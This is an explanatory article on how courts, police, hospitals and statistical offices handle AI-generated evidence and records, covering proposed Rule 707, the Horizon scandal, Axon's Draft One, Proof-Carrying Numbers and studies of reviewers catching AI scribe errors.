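The Department of Justice believed that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal dealt with speculative future needs, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. A few commenters also saw no problem yet and wanted the committee to wait and see how AI develops, Furman reports. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI output without expert testimony, especially in criminal cases.

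The problem may be more common than it looks. An officer may run a facial recognition search and report the match without knowing how the system works. If no lawyer objects, the judge has nothing to rule on, so the evidence can go in without leaving a reported decision. If the department is right that Rule 702 already applies, the new rule would mostly restate the law while creating some disputes about what counts as AI.

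Those disputes could be considerable. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, but the redraft's definition of AI, taken from a 2020 statute, is also broad. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people have set. Read literally, the definition could include a car navigation system that estimates arrival times.

Business groups had other concerns. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which promotes free enterprise, supported the proposal's goals but argued that its text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. For example, a party with a weak case could offer a printout, which the other side cannot cross-examine, instead of calling its expert. The redraft partly prevents this by requiring an expert. In its paper for the October meeting, *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*,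 Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, still asked whether the rules are necessary at all.

Plaintiffs' lawyers also took part, through the American Association for Justice's *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026). Any new requirement for admitting evidence matters to them because plaintiffs usually carry the burden of proof and so need more evidence admitted than defendants do. Some defendants could benefit from the rule, however. Steptoe's *AI in the Courtroom* gives the example of someone accused of fraud who wants to answer the government with an AI-driven forensic accounting report. Under the rule, that defendant would know what to prove about the system before a jury could see the report.

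### A damages figure that changed from one computer to the next

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York court that handles wills and trusts showed what such a test can expose. The beneficiary of a family trust complained that the trustee had kept a property in the Bahamas for too long. The beneficiary's expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what the trust would have gained if the trustee had sold the property earlier and invested the money. Ranson used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot built on a language model, to cross-check the calculations.

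Under questioning, Ranson could not recall what prompt he had given Copilot, say what sources it had used, or explain how it produced an answer. He insisted that experts in his field generally accepted using such tools, but could not name a publication that supported this.

The judge, Jonathan Schopf, then tried Copilot on three of the court's computers. He asked for the value of $250,000 invested in a particular Vanguard fund from the end of 2004 to the end of January 2021. The first computer returned $949,070.97, which differed from Ranson's figure. The second returned $948,209.63, and the third a little more than $951,000. Schopf also asked whether Copilot's calculations were reliable enough for court, and the reply recommended having experts verify them.

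The three answers differed by about 0.3%. Schopf acknowledged that this was a small difference, but thought that any variation called Copilot's reliability as a source of evidence into question. He rejected the damages claim for this and other reasons. He also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before introducing it, and that such evidence should go through a *Frye* hearing. Other judges do not have to follow this ruling.

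The lost prompt was probably a more serious problem than the variation in Copilot's answers. Without the prompt, neither the trustee's lawyers nor the judge could repeat the check that Ranson said he had made. As for the variation, two appraisers can easily disagree about the value of a house by more than 0.3%, and courts hear from both. Even three identical answers would not have shown that Copilot was right, because a model can repeat the same mistake. To check its answer, someone would have had to calculate the correct value from the fund's published returns, which can be done in an ordinary spreadsheet.

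Experts still run into this kind of trouble. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reports on a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in which an expert used ChatGPT to help create his report.

Another case from 2024 shows that strict tests can also count against a criminal defendant. In *State v. Puloka*, a man accused of killing three people outside a bar near Seattle wanted to show the jury a bystander's phone video that his side had sharpened with an AI program. A forensic analyst for the prosecution testified that the program had added and altered visual detail. The judge excluded the sharpened version because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the method, and worried that admitting it would lead to a trial within a trial about how the program worked. The defence still had the original video, so the ruling hurt it less than if the AI version had been its only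 evidence.

### The English presumption that computers work

English courts, by contrast, presume that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. Judges originally developed this presumption for mechanical devices such as traffic lights, which usually work and whose faults are often easy to see.

In criminal cases, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record's accuracy. In 1997 the Law Commission, the official body that recommends changes to the law, advised repealing the section. It thought most computer errors were either immediately detectable or came from mistakes in the data people entered. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and the general presumption replaced it the following year.

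The Post Office was then equipping its branches with Horizon, an accounting system built by the company now called Fujitsu. Self-employed agents called subpostmasters ran most of these branches, and they often had to make up the difference when they held less cash than Horizon showed.

A fault found in 2015 shows how Horizon could create a shortfall. A subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, was moving £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch. The screen froze when the subpostmaster confirmed the delivery, and further presses of the key recorded the same cash again. Horizon showed £32,000 where there was only £8,000, so £24,000 appeared to be missing. An auditor who compared the cash with the accounts would have found the same discrepancy that a theft would leave.

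The Horizon prosecutions are a strong argument for having an outside body test a system. Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015 in cases that involved Horizon data, and the Post Office brought about 700 of these prosecutions. In those cases it was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and it also controlled much of the access to the evidence about Horizon.

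In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Her lawyers had repeatedly sought more information about Horizon's faults. Under the presumption, a defendant had to point to some evidence that the computer was wrong, but the error logs most likely to contain it belonged to Fujitsu.

The High Court found in 2019 that Horizon contained bugs, errors and defects that could cause shortfalls in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the rest in England, Wales and Northern Ireland with a single law.

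The presumption was only one cause of the convictions. The Court of Appeal based its decision on the Post Office's failure to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. The old section 69 might not have prevented the convictions, since a Fujitsu employee could have testified that the system was working properly, and Fujitsu witnesses did defend it in court. But the presumption made the lack of disclosure more damaging, because a prosecutor who did not mention any faults did not have to prove that there were none.

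In *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021), the barrister Paul Marshall and a group of lawyers and computer scientists proposed a two-stage alternative. A party relying on disputed computer evidence would first disclose records such as known errors, audits and changes to the software. If these raised real doubt, the party would have to prove that the evidence was reliable. The first stage would take little work for a well-run system, because its operator should already have these records.

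In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases. The ministry wanted to address software-generated evidence without requiring proof of reliability for every text message or digital photograph. The call closed in April 2025 and did not itself change the law.

The presumption that a computer was working properly suits a language model even less well than it suited Horizon. Horizon's faults were departures from what its designers intended, but an AI scribe that invents a diagnosis may be running just as its developer built it. Proof that the scribe was working properly would therefore be very weak evidence in court that its note is true.

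### What a hearing costs

A reliability hearing can cost more than the evidence is worth. If an expert charges $400 an hour and needs 25 hours to examine a model and testify, the bill is $10,000. That may be reasonable in a $3 million claim, but it would be two-thirds of the amount at stake in a $15,000 dispute. The other side may need an expert as well.

Rule 707 would at least place the initial burden of showing that a machine is reliable on the party that chose to use it. This matters most in criminal cases, because a prosecutor can reuse the same validation studies in hundreds of trials, while a defendant has only one trial. The notice requirement would also give the parties time to agree that a system is reliable enough, or to drop it.

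Courts do not have to retest familiar technology in every case. The redraft exempts facts that a judge may accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them, and American judges have long treated the basic reliability of police radar this way. In England, the breath-test readings that police rely on in court must come from an approved type of machine, so one official approval covers many prosecutions. Language models would be harder to approve this way, because a supplier may replace a model within months.

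### Whether judges can do it

Judges are trained in law, and a correct error rate can mislead someone who does not know how to apply it. Suppose a facial recognition system wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000. If the police compare a robber's photograph with 10 million driving licence pictures, they should expect about 100 false matches. A judge who hears only that the system is wrong 0.001% of the time might let the jury give far too much weight to a match.

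In 2009 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed older forensic methods such as comparing bite marks and hairs. It found that only DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a specific person consistently and with a high degree of certainty. Even so, courts had admitted bite-mark and hair comparisons for decades, including the 16 years after *Daubert*.

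This is a strong reason not to rely on judges alone, but it does not mean they should leave the question to the producer. Federal judges can appoint their own experts, though they rarely do. They can also give more weight to tests by independent bodies, as the draft note suggests. A judge can notice that nobody outside the company has tested a model, or that an expert cannot remember the prompt, without understanding how the model works.

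### The records that no court sees

Most records never reach a courtroom. A hospital may produce a million notes a year and have to defend a few dozen of them. The possibility of a lawsuit may encourage it to keep transcripts and test results, but it has little reason to keep them for records that seem unlikely to be disputed. Courts also usually act late. By the time a judge considers a bank's loan-loss provision, investors have already bought and sold shares based on it.

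Even in court, Rule 707 might not apply to many of these records. It covers AI output only where a human witness would need to be an expert to say the same thing. A scribe's summary of what a patient said would probably not be covered. A diagnosis the scribe suggested might be, but a hospital could argue that the physician adopted the diagnosis by signing the note.

Other outside bodies would have to cover the rest, and their coverage is now uneven. The FDA authorises software that diagnoses eye disease but generally does not review an AI scribe that only documents a visit. UK accreditation examines a series of statistics only if the producer requests it.

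A public body could test the most widely used scribes on the same set of recorded visits, repeat the test for each major version, and publish the error rates. One test would serve thousands of clinics, most of which could not afford their own. Whoever sets this up has to decide who pays for it, because if developers choose and pay their testers, as companies do with their auditors, the testers will also gain from a good result.

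## The view that machine origin should be marked and drafts kept

In May 2025, a healthcare worker told California legislators about an AI tool that had described an HIV-positive patient as an "intravenous drug user" when the patient had only mentioned pine needles in the yard. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), which recounts the testimony, attributes the error to a statistical association between HIV and needles. A doctor who later read that line in a signed chart would probably assume that a colleague had a reason for writing it. If the chart marked the line as machine-written and the clinic had kept the transcript, the doctor could quickly find the patient's remark about pine needles.

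Supporters of this view want records to show which parts a machine produced, and want institutions to keep the drafts. Although neither step makes a record more accurate by itself, marking shows readers where to be careful, and a saved draft lets someone find out later how an error got in. A language model may not write the same text twice, so a deleted draft may be impossible to recreate.

In the United States, much of the argument is about police reports. Prosecutors use them to decide whether to charge someone, and judges to decide whether to hold that person before trial, often before any lawyer has watched video of the incident.

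### From body-camera audio to a police report

Axon, a large supplier of police body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that writes reports. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) explains the steps. When the officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and software transcribes it. About five minutes later, the officer can start a draft by choosing the recordings and entering the type of incident, the severity of the charge, and a length between 200 and 800 words. The program suggests details that the transcript seems to lack, and the officer can type or dictate notes. A language model then turns the transcript and notes into a narrative, which by default is in the first person, as if the officer had written it.

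Draft One works from sound, so it cannot record that a suspect was limping unless somebody mentions it. It leaves bracketed gaps for missing information, and Axon advises officers to describe aloud what they see. An assistant police chief in Portage, Michigan, says in Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026) that this habit makes reports more accurate. But the microphone also picks up background sound. In Heber City, Utah, an AI-drafted report described an officer turning into a frog because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing nearby, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026).

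A police department can make Draft One insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, which the officer must delete before submitting the report. The department can also require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words. By default, the program does not draft reports about felonies or arrests. The officer also types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report and are willing to testify to its accuracy.

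### What happens to the first draft

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, investigated Axon's Draft One in 2025 and found that the original draft disappeared once the officer had pasted the text into a report and closed the window. An Axon product manager had said publicly that this was deliberate, because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches for our customers". Another Axon employee pointed out that nobody expects an officer using a word processor to save every version.

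EFF replied that a word processor records one person's thinking, while Draft One produces a text that the officer then edits. EFF's argument is the better one because a court needs to know where a statement came from. If a report describes a suspect making a threatening gesture, the officer may have seen it, or the model may have inferred it from the audio. Without the draft, officers can blame the machine for false statements they wrote themselves, and they cannot prove it when the machine was at fault.

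Axon has since built a setting that keeps drafts, which it scheduled for release in December 2025 in response to new laws. The setting is off until a department turns it on. It saves the model's first draft so a supervisor can compare it with the final report, but it does not save the versions in between.

It also does not save the notes that the officer typed or dictated, although a log shows whether there were any. Suppose the draft says that a driver smelled of alcohol. Someone may have said so on the recording, the officer may have put it in the notes, or the model may have made it up. The recording shows whether anyone said it, but if nobody did, a reader cannot tell from the saved draft whether it came from the officer or the model.

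### What California and Utah require

California's governor signed a law known as SB 524 on October 10, 2025, as Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* reports. The text, which an archive of AI laws reproduces as AGORA's *California SB 524*, applies to AI that drafts reports from camera recordings or from an officer's dictation. It has four main requirements:

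- The report must name each AI program the officer used, and state prominently that AI wrote the report "either fully or in part".
- The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct.
- The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report.
- For the same period, the agency must keep a record of who used the AI and which footage it worked from.

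The state's public defenders sponsored the bill. In a California Senate press release, their director argued that too often "police narratives become the default truth." Associations of police chiefs and officers opposed the bill.

An officer who dislikes the first draft can add details and generate another. The law does not clearly require the agency to keep the second draft, even if the final report is based on it. It also does not require the agency to record the model version or the officer's notes.

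Utah's law, in force since May 2025, requires less. Under the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a police report containing AI-generated content must include a disclosure, and its author must certify that they have read and reviewed it for accuracy. Police do not have to keep the draft, so a defence lawyer can learn that AI contributed to a report without being able to find out what the AI wrote.

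In February 2026, the senator behind that law proposed a bill on how departments disclose their use of these tools. Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would make each department publish which safeguards it requires, which it does not use, and which its officers may switch off. A defence lawyer could then learn whether the officer had to find errors deliberately planted in the draft. The bill also states that breaking these rules does not prevent the use of the resulting evidence, which would give departments less reason to comply.

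### A judge who needed more than a label

In November 2026, a judge in Maricopa County, Arizona, released a man suspected of drink-driving because the arrest report disclosed the use of AI. The judge said the report made it impossible to determine probable cause (reasonable grounds to believe the man had committed a crime) (Hatchett, 2026, *Maricopa County court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*). He did not rule out the case returning to court (ABC News, 2026, *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report*).

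The county's prosecutors then sent police agencies proposed wording for AI disclosures. The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) explains that the court had found too little information about AI's role in two cases, this one and a domestic violence arrest.

At least one reader in this case took the label seriously, but a judge can learn little from a label alone. AI might have corrected the trooper's grammar or supplied the claim that the driver was swerving, and the judge would need to know which. A saved draft and the recording could have helped the judge find out.

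If disclosing the use of AI can get a suspect released, officers may have an incentive to hide it. A disclosure rule therefore needs a way to catch people who break it. Suppliers' records could help, since EFF found that Axon tracked internally which reports had used Draft One, even when a police department could not list them itself.

### Keeping AI out of some records

Some prosecutors have decided that labelling AI-assisted police reports is not enough. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept narratives written with AI assistance. In its memo, which EFF quotes, the office wrote that it did "not fear advances in technology" but had concerns about some current products, and that it hoped to rely on such reports in the near future. Kym Worthy, the prosecutor in Wayne County, Michigan, has not refused such reports, but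 she has warned police chiefs that AI errors could jeopardise cases and is working on a policy.

The case for a ban is stronger for police reports than for most records, because a police report is a witness's account. An auditor does not much care who writes a summary of board minutes if it is accurate, but a jury wants to know what the officer saw and remembers. An officer who reads a fluent draft before recalling the incident may later have trouble separating memory from the draft, and the tool's error rate would not measure this.

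A ban also gives up less if the tool saves little time. A randomised trial published in 2024 found no measurable difference in how long officers took to write reports. Daily Press reports that a 2025 follow-up found officers and supervisors perceived improvements in both time and quality, but impressions are weaker evidence of time saved than a measurement. The tools have changed since the randomised trial, so this argument for a ban may not last.

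Enforcement is difficult in practice because a prosecutor who receives a well-written report usually cannot tell whether an officer produced it with a chatbot at home. A department that allows one approved tool and keeps its drafts may know more about its reports than one that forbids AI but cannot check whether officers use it.

Statistical agencies face a similar choice about chatbots that answer the public's questions. In *Setting the Standard*, written for the Data Foundation, Turbes (2024) argued that agencies should generally keep generative AI out of public-facing services but could still use it internally, for example to draft documents or test code, where staff can check the results. For the public, Turbes preferred "extractive" systems, which find a figure in an official database and display it without composing new text around it. A user asking about unemployment in one region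 would get the exact figure and a link to the table. This would prevent many errors, but it would not stop people from asking a commercial chatbot instead.

### What a useful trail contains

Keeping the first draft is a good start, but an investigator who wants to know how "intravenous drug user" entered a chart would need six things:

- **The model version.** If an update caused the error, the clinic can look for other notes that the same version drafted.
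- **The prompt.** This includes standing instructions from the supplier as well as anything the user typed. In *Matter of Weber*, nobody could repeat the expert's Copilot check because the expert could not recall the prompt.
- **The source.** The recording shows what the patient said, and the transcript shows whether the software misheard it.
- **The draft.** If the phrase is already there, the physician did not add it while editing.
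- **The edits.** These show what the physician changed and when, including any correct statement they removed.
- **The approver.** The clinic needs the name of the person who signed and the time they did so. A signature ten seconds after a long note appeared on the screen suggests that nobody read it.

California's law covers the source, the draft and the approver, but does not expressly require the other three. Statistical offices may find these records easier to keep than hospitals would, because version control is already part of good practice in statistical offices and one coding run can cover a whole survey, while a hospital would need a separate trail for every note.

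### Official figures that chatbots repeat

A chatbot can misquote a figure even when a national statistical office has documented it thoroughly. The World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* points out that a model can cite the right dataset and still give the wrong number, and that the citation makes the error more convincing.

The World Bank's proposed remedy is to check each number just before it appears on the screen. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) illustrates the method with the Philippines' economic growth in 2024, which was about 5.7% according to official data.

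1. A user asks for the growth rate. The system retrieves it from the database together with an identifier and details such as the country and year.
2. The model writes a sentence and puts a hidden tag containing the identifier around the number.
3. A separate program uses the tag to look up the original value and compares the two.
4. The program applies a rule chosen in advance. The rule might require an exact match, allow rounding, treat "5K" and "5,000" as equal, or accept a small difference if the text says "about".
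5. If the number passes, the user sees a check mark. If it fails, the user sees a warning. A number without a tag gets no mark, and the user should treat it as unverified.

Only the separate program can display a check mark for an answer. If the model types a check mark or the word "verified" into its answer, the program ignores it.

The choice of rule matters a great deal. In the World Bank's demonstration, the database held 5.69201612823412 and the model wrote 5.69. The rule required an exact match, so the user saw a warning about a harmless piece of rounding. A looser rule can let real errors through. Solatorio's rounding rule is:

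round_d(v̂) = round_d(v*)

Here v̂ is the displayed number, v* is the original value, and d is the number of decimal places. With d = 0, if the model writes 6%, both sides round to 6 and the number passes. But 6.4% also rounds to 6, so it passes too, even though it is wrong. A publisher could prevent this by requiring the displayed number to equal the rounded original, v̂ = round_d(v*).

### What the check mark proves

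A check mark proves that the number matches its source under the chosen rule. Solatorio says this means "correspondence to a chosen source, not ultimate truth". If Statistics Netherlands had published its model's greatly inflated count of online platforms, a chatbot could have repeated it with a check mark.

The program also does not check the words around the number. If the model put the Philippine growth rate, correctly tagged, into a sentence about Indonesia, the numbers would still match. The user could discover the mistake by opening the details behind the mark, but many would not look. In the demonstration, the model wrote that growth in 2024 was "projected" to be 5.69%. The program flagged the rounding, but it could not have flagged "projected", a word that the retrieved data did not contain.

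The method does not yet cover figures that the model calculates, such as the difference between two countries' growth rates. Solatorio also warns that users may take the mark as approval of the whole answer, and that data providers may hesitate to take part if they fear liability. Even with these limits, the method is useful because misquoted figures are common, and it catches many of them dependably and needs few resources.

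A correct number can also lose the information that people need to interpret it. In July 2026, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, warned that a figure can reach a chatbot's user without its reference period, its revision footnote or the name of the office that produced it. The OECD also asked whether getting official statistics through AI would raise people's trust in them, because the answers are easier to use, or lower it, because people no longer know who produced the number. It found no clear evidence either way.

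An accreditation badge gives users of British statistics a reason to rely on a figure, but a chatbot may drop the badge and present accredited and unaccredited figures in the same confident tone. Users might then trust them all equally, even figures that the office never published, so more trust would not necessarily be good.

### Drafts can expose people

Axon's worry about "disclosure headaches" has some basis. In a criminal case, the defence can use any difference between the AI draft and the final report to question the officer, even when the officer was right to make the change. An officer who expects to defend every change might make fewer. A hospital could have the same problem if a patient's lawyer obtained the AI draft of a note.

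California's law reduces this risk by stating that a draft is not the officer's statement. The trouble that drafts still cause prosecutors is largely the reason for keeping them. A defendant whose alleged confession first appeared in a machine's summary has a strong interest in seeing that summary, and the prosecution's inconvenience is a weak reason for destroying it.

Privacy is a more serious objection. A camera at a domestic dispute may record a neighbour mentioning an illness. If the model includes this in the draft and the officer rightly deletes it, the saved draft still contains it. The recording does too, but text is much easier to search and copy. Institutions can restrict access to drafts and delete them when they delete the final record. In one of Axon's records systems, deleting a report also deletes its drafts, but in another nobody can delete the report or its drafts.

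### What if everything carries a label?

People learn to ignore a warning they see every day. If AI helps with nearly every police report, the sentence California requires will appear on nearly all of them, and it will be the same whether the machine wrote the whole narrative or one line. More specific wording can help. AGORA labels the summary on its page about the California law as machine-generated and not yet reviewed by an editor, so readers know which part to doubt and why. Turbes's article ends with a note that AI assisted with it, but the note doesn't identify which parts.

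Even if nobody reads a label, it can help staff find records later. When someone asked the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, for its AI-drafted reports, staff searched for the words "Draft One" in the standard disclosure and found more than 3,000 from about four months. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, which had no such disclosure, told the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) that they could not produce a list. If Axon, which makes Draft One, discovered that one version of its model often transcribed street names incorrectly, the Palm Beach sheriff's office would know which reports to check.

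Lawmakers can also limit what needs a label. Utah requires one on any police record that generative AI helped to create, which could include a report that an AI tool checked for spelling. The 2026 bill would exempt spelling and office tools from the list of safeguards that departments publish, but not from the label requirement. California's narrower definition, which focuses on tools that draft the narrative, is more likely to keep the label informative.

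If most records eventually involve AI, it may make more sense to mark what a person or program has checked. Proof-Carrying Numbers already treats any unmarked number as unverified, whoever or whatever wrote it. A clinical note could similarly mark the statements the physician had compared with the recording, although a hurried physician could mark them without listening to it.

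## Do the people who sign catch the errors?

A signature is more informative if signers usually find the serious errors in a draft. Research on AI scribes has mostly measured other things, such as the time they save. In *From authoring to editing*, Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) point out that relying on a human reviewer assumes that the reviewer can spot the errors and that the review takes place. They argue that published studies of scribes in use test neither assumption. The direct evidence comes from experiments, many of them small, on tasks that only resemble signing a note or an audit opinion.

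### Errors in the drafts at UC Davis

The University of California, Davis health system tested an AI scribe in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians volunteered, mostly from family practice and internal medicine, and used it for 7,545 notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the physicians rated 356 of the drafts, recording any errors and scoring each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

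| Problem | Drafts affected | Drafts scored 4 or 5 for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real remark wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

About two-thirds of the drafts had no problems, and some had more than one. In 19 drafts (5.3%), the physician scored an error 4 or 5. One wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. A third left out the patient's weight loss and fatigue.

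These figures describe drafts before correction. The physicians may have removed every error they reported, and the study did not check the signed notes for remaining errors.

The ratings probably missed some errors too. Physicians rated drafts of their own visits, typically about four hours afterwards, and nobody independently compared the drafts with recordings. A physician who has forgotten that a patient mentioned fatigue won't notice that the draft leaves it out when rating it, and probably won't notice when signing the note either. The study is therefore least reliable for the errors that reviewers are most likely to miss.

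Using volunteers could bias the result in either direction. Leung (2025), in *AI Scribes in Health Care*, warns that volunteers in such pilots may favour the technology, which could make them lenient. But most of the physicians rated fewer than the 20 drafts the hospital had asked for. Some may have rated drafts mainly when they had a mistake to report, which would make the scribe look worse than it was.

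### What an unedited note shows

The scribe's supplier could provide note-by-note editing data for only 960 notes. In the median note, physicians changed 9% of the words. They left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged.

The physicians may still have read the 143 notes they left unchanged, and a physician who reads a correct draft carefully and signs it as it is has done the job properly. If two-thirds of these 960 drafts also had no problems, about 650 needed no correction, more than four times the number that physicians left alone. They must then have edited about 500 drafts that contained no errors, perhaps to suit their own style.

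Edits are also poor evidence of a careful reading, because a physician can reword the treatment plan without looking at the patient's history. The average share of words that individual physicians at UC Davis changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, and much of that range may reflect taste. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports a survey of 141 general practitioners in Britain who use scribes. In it, 41% said they correct nearly all their documents, 16% said they correct a tenth or fewer, and 44% said they see errors in 10–30% of documents, though the doctors could report only the errors they had noticed.

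### How many errors would reach the record

If the 5.3% rate held for all 7,545 notes, about 400 drafts contained a potentially serious error. The number left in the record depends on how many the physicians caught:

| Share of errors caught | Serious errors left in the record |
|---|---|
| 80% | 80 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 4 |

The starting figure is uncertain. Even if the 356 rated drafts were a random sample, the true number of faulty drafts could plausibly be anywhere from about 260 to 620. Many of these errors would also be harmless, because a later doctor might ask the patient again or never need the information.

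Even if physicians catch most errors, they can miss many once a scribe is widely used. UC Davis has more than 1.9 million patient encounters a year. If physicians used the scribe for a quarter of them and caught 95% of the serious errors, they would still sign more than 1,200 notes a year containing a serious error.

### Experiments with planted errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) directly measured how often physicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington each reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with it adequately, according to a summary by epocrates.

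For each error, seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent the faulty draft without editing it. At least four others must have edited the draft but left the error in, which is the clearest evidence that edits are a bad measure of checking.

At the same catch rate, 260 to 300 of the 400 serious errors at UC Davis would have reached the record. The real figure was probably lower, because a physician who signs a clinical note was at the visit, while the physicians in the experiment were answering simulated messages and could not harm anyone. But the experiment makes it hard to assume a 95% catch rate without measuring it.

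Training in AI does not ensure that people catch its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. One group saw the original advice, and the other saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Average diagnostic scores were 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the partly faulty advice. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 23 percentage points lower.

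The trial had no group without AI, so some of that gap may reflect help the second group never received rather than harm from the faulty advice. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an experiment with radiologists that separates the two better, conducted by Taib and colleagues using 60 mammograms. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed a cancer, radiologists working alone found 71% of the cancers, while those using the AI found 39%. Eye-tracking also showed that radiologists searched the images slightly less in these cases when they used the AI.

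The AI's false alarms did not mislead the radiologists in the same way. Those using the AI dismissed 39% of the 14 cases it wrongly flagged, compared with 21% for those working alone. These results suggest that an AI's failure to flag a problem is more dangerous than a false alarm. They do not show whether AI helps or harms screening overall, because the test set contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see.

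Human review works better in some settings. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, cites a study of speech-recognition notes in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech-recognition mistakes are often easier to see than a language model's, because a misheard word can turn a sentence into nonsense.

Evidence from real clinics is also somewhat reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes whether a chatbot had assisted with the consultation. They did little better than chance, so the physicians were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. The analysis did not test how often physicians caught the chatbot's mistakes.

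### Why auditors sometimes ignore AI

In several experiments, auditors have given AI too little weight. *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* describes one with 170 senior staff from the four largest audit firms. Each played the auditor of a bank whose loan-loss provision looked too low, possibly overstating its earnings by $28 million. All of them saw the same evidence from the audit firm against the bank's figure, but some read that human specialists had produced it and others that an AI system had.

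The source of the contrary evidence mattered only when the bank had used a structured method based on market data. In that case, auditors proposed an average correction of $11.2 million if the evidence came from AI and $19.8 million if it came from people. When the bank had relied on its loan officers' judgement, the two averages were close. The finding is somewhat fragile, because the analysis left out 29 people who misidentified a key feature of the case, and the pattern is not statistically significant when they are included. Only 4% of the participants had ever worked with AI on an audit.

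Later work helps explain when this happens. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, found signs of aversion to AI when the specialist's explanation was less specific. Moone (2026), in *Study*, describes two experiments with experienced auditors in the Netherlands, in which those who had just written about their weakest professional skill were more likely to discount good AI-supported advice than those who had written about their strongest. In an article for the Illinois CPA Society (2026), the researchers suggest that what looks like aversion to algorithms may be "self-protection" by people who feel the profession is leaving their expertise behind.

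Auditors and their clients do not always resist AI. Gies Business' *Study* (2025) reports that when a patent's value was hard to estimate, auditors relied more on an algorithm that kept learning from new information than on a fixed one. Researchers at the Wisconsin School of Business found that managers at companies that use AI accepted an auditor's evidence more readily when it came from AI than when it came from a human.

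The medical and auditing results conflict much less if people tend to leave the existing text or figure alone. A physician reviewing a note starts with the AI's draft, so doing nothing means accepting it. The auditor in the bank experiment started with the client's figure, so accepting the AI's evidence meant changing that figure and arguing with a client who was confident in it.

Auditors show the same tendency when no AI is involved. In *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy* (Bonner and Majors, 2025), 111 staff auditors rated 19 risks at a company, 14 of which had changed since the previous year. Some received forms already filled in with last year's ratings, and others received blank forms with last year's ratings in a separate file. Those with the filled-in forms were worse at spotting the changes.

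The mammogram results also fit this explanation, since a radiologist can move on when the AI flags nothing, while a flag calls for more work. But it does not explain why faulty advice misled the physicians in Pakistan, who had no draft to leave alone. The AI label can also matter by itself. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the correct one if they believed the score came from AI. The label made no clear difference when the score was too generous.

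None of these experiments tested an auditor reading an AI summary of board minutes, as in the FRC's example. In that example, the AI's summary is the existing text, so the physicians' failures are probably a better guide than the auditors' scepticism. AI errors get past reviewers in finance. In a survey reported in Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, 26% of respondents said errors had reached their board or an external audience.

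### Do better drafts get worse reviews?

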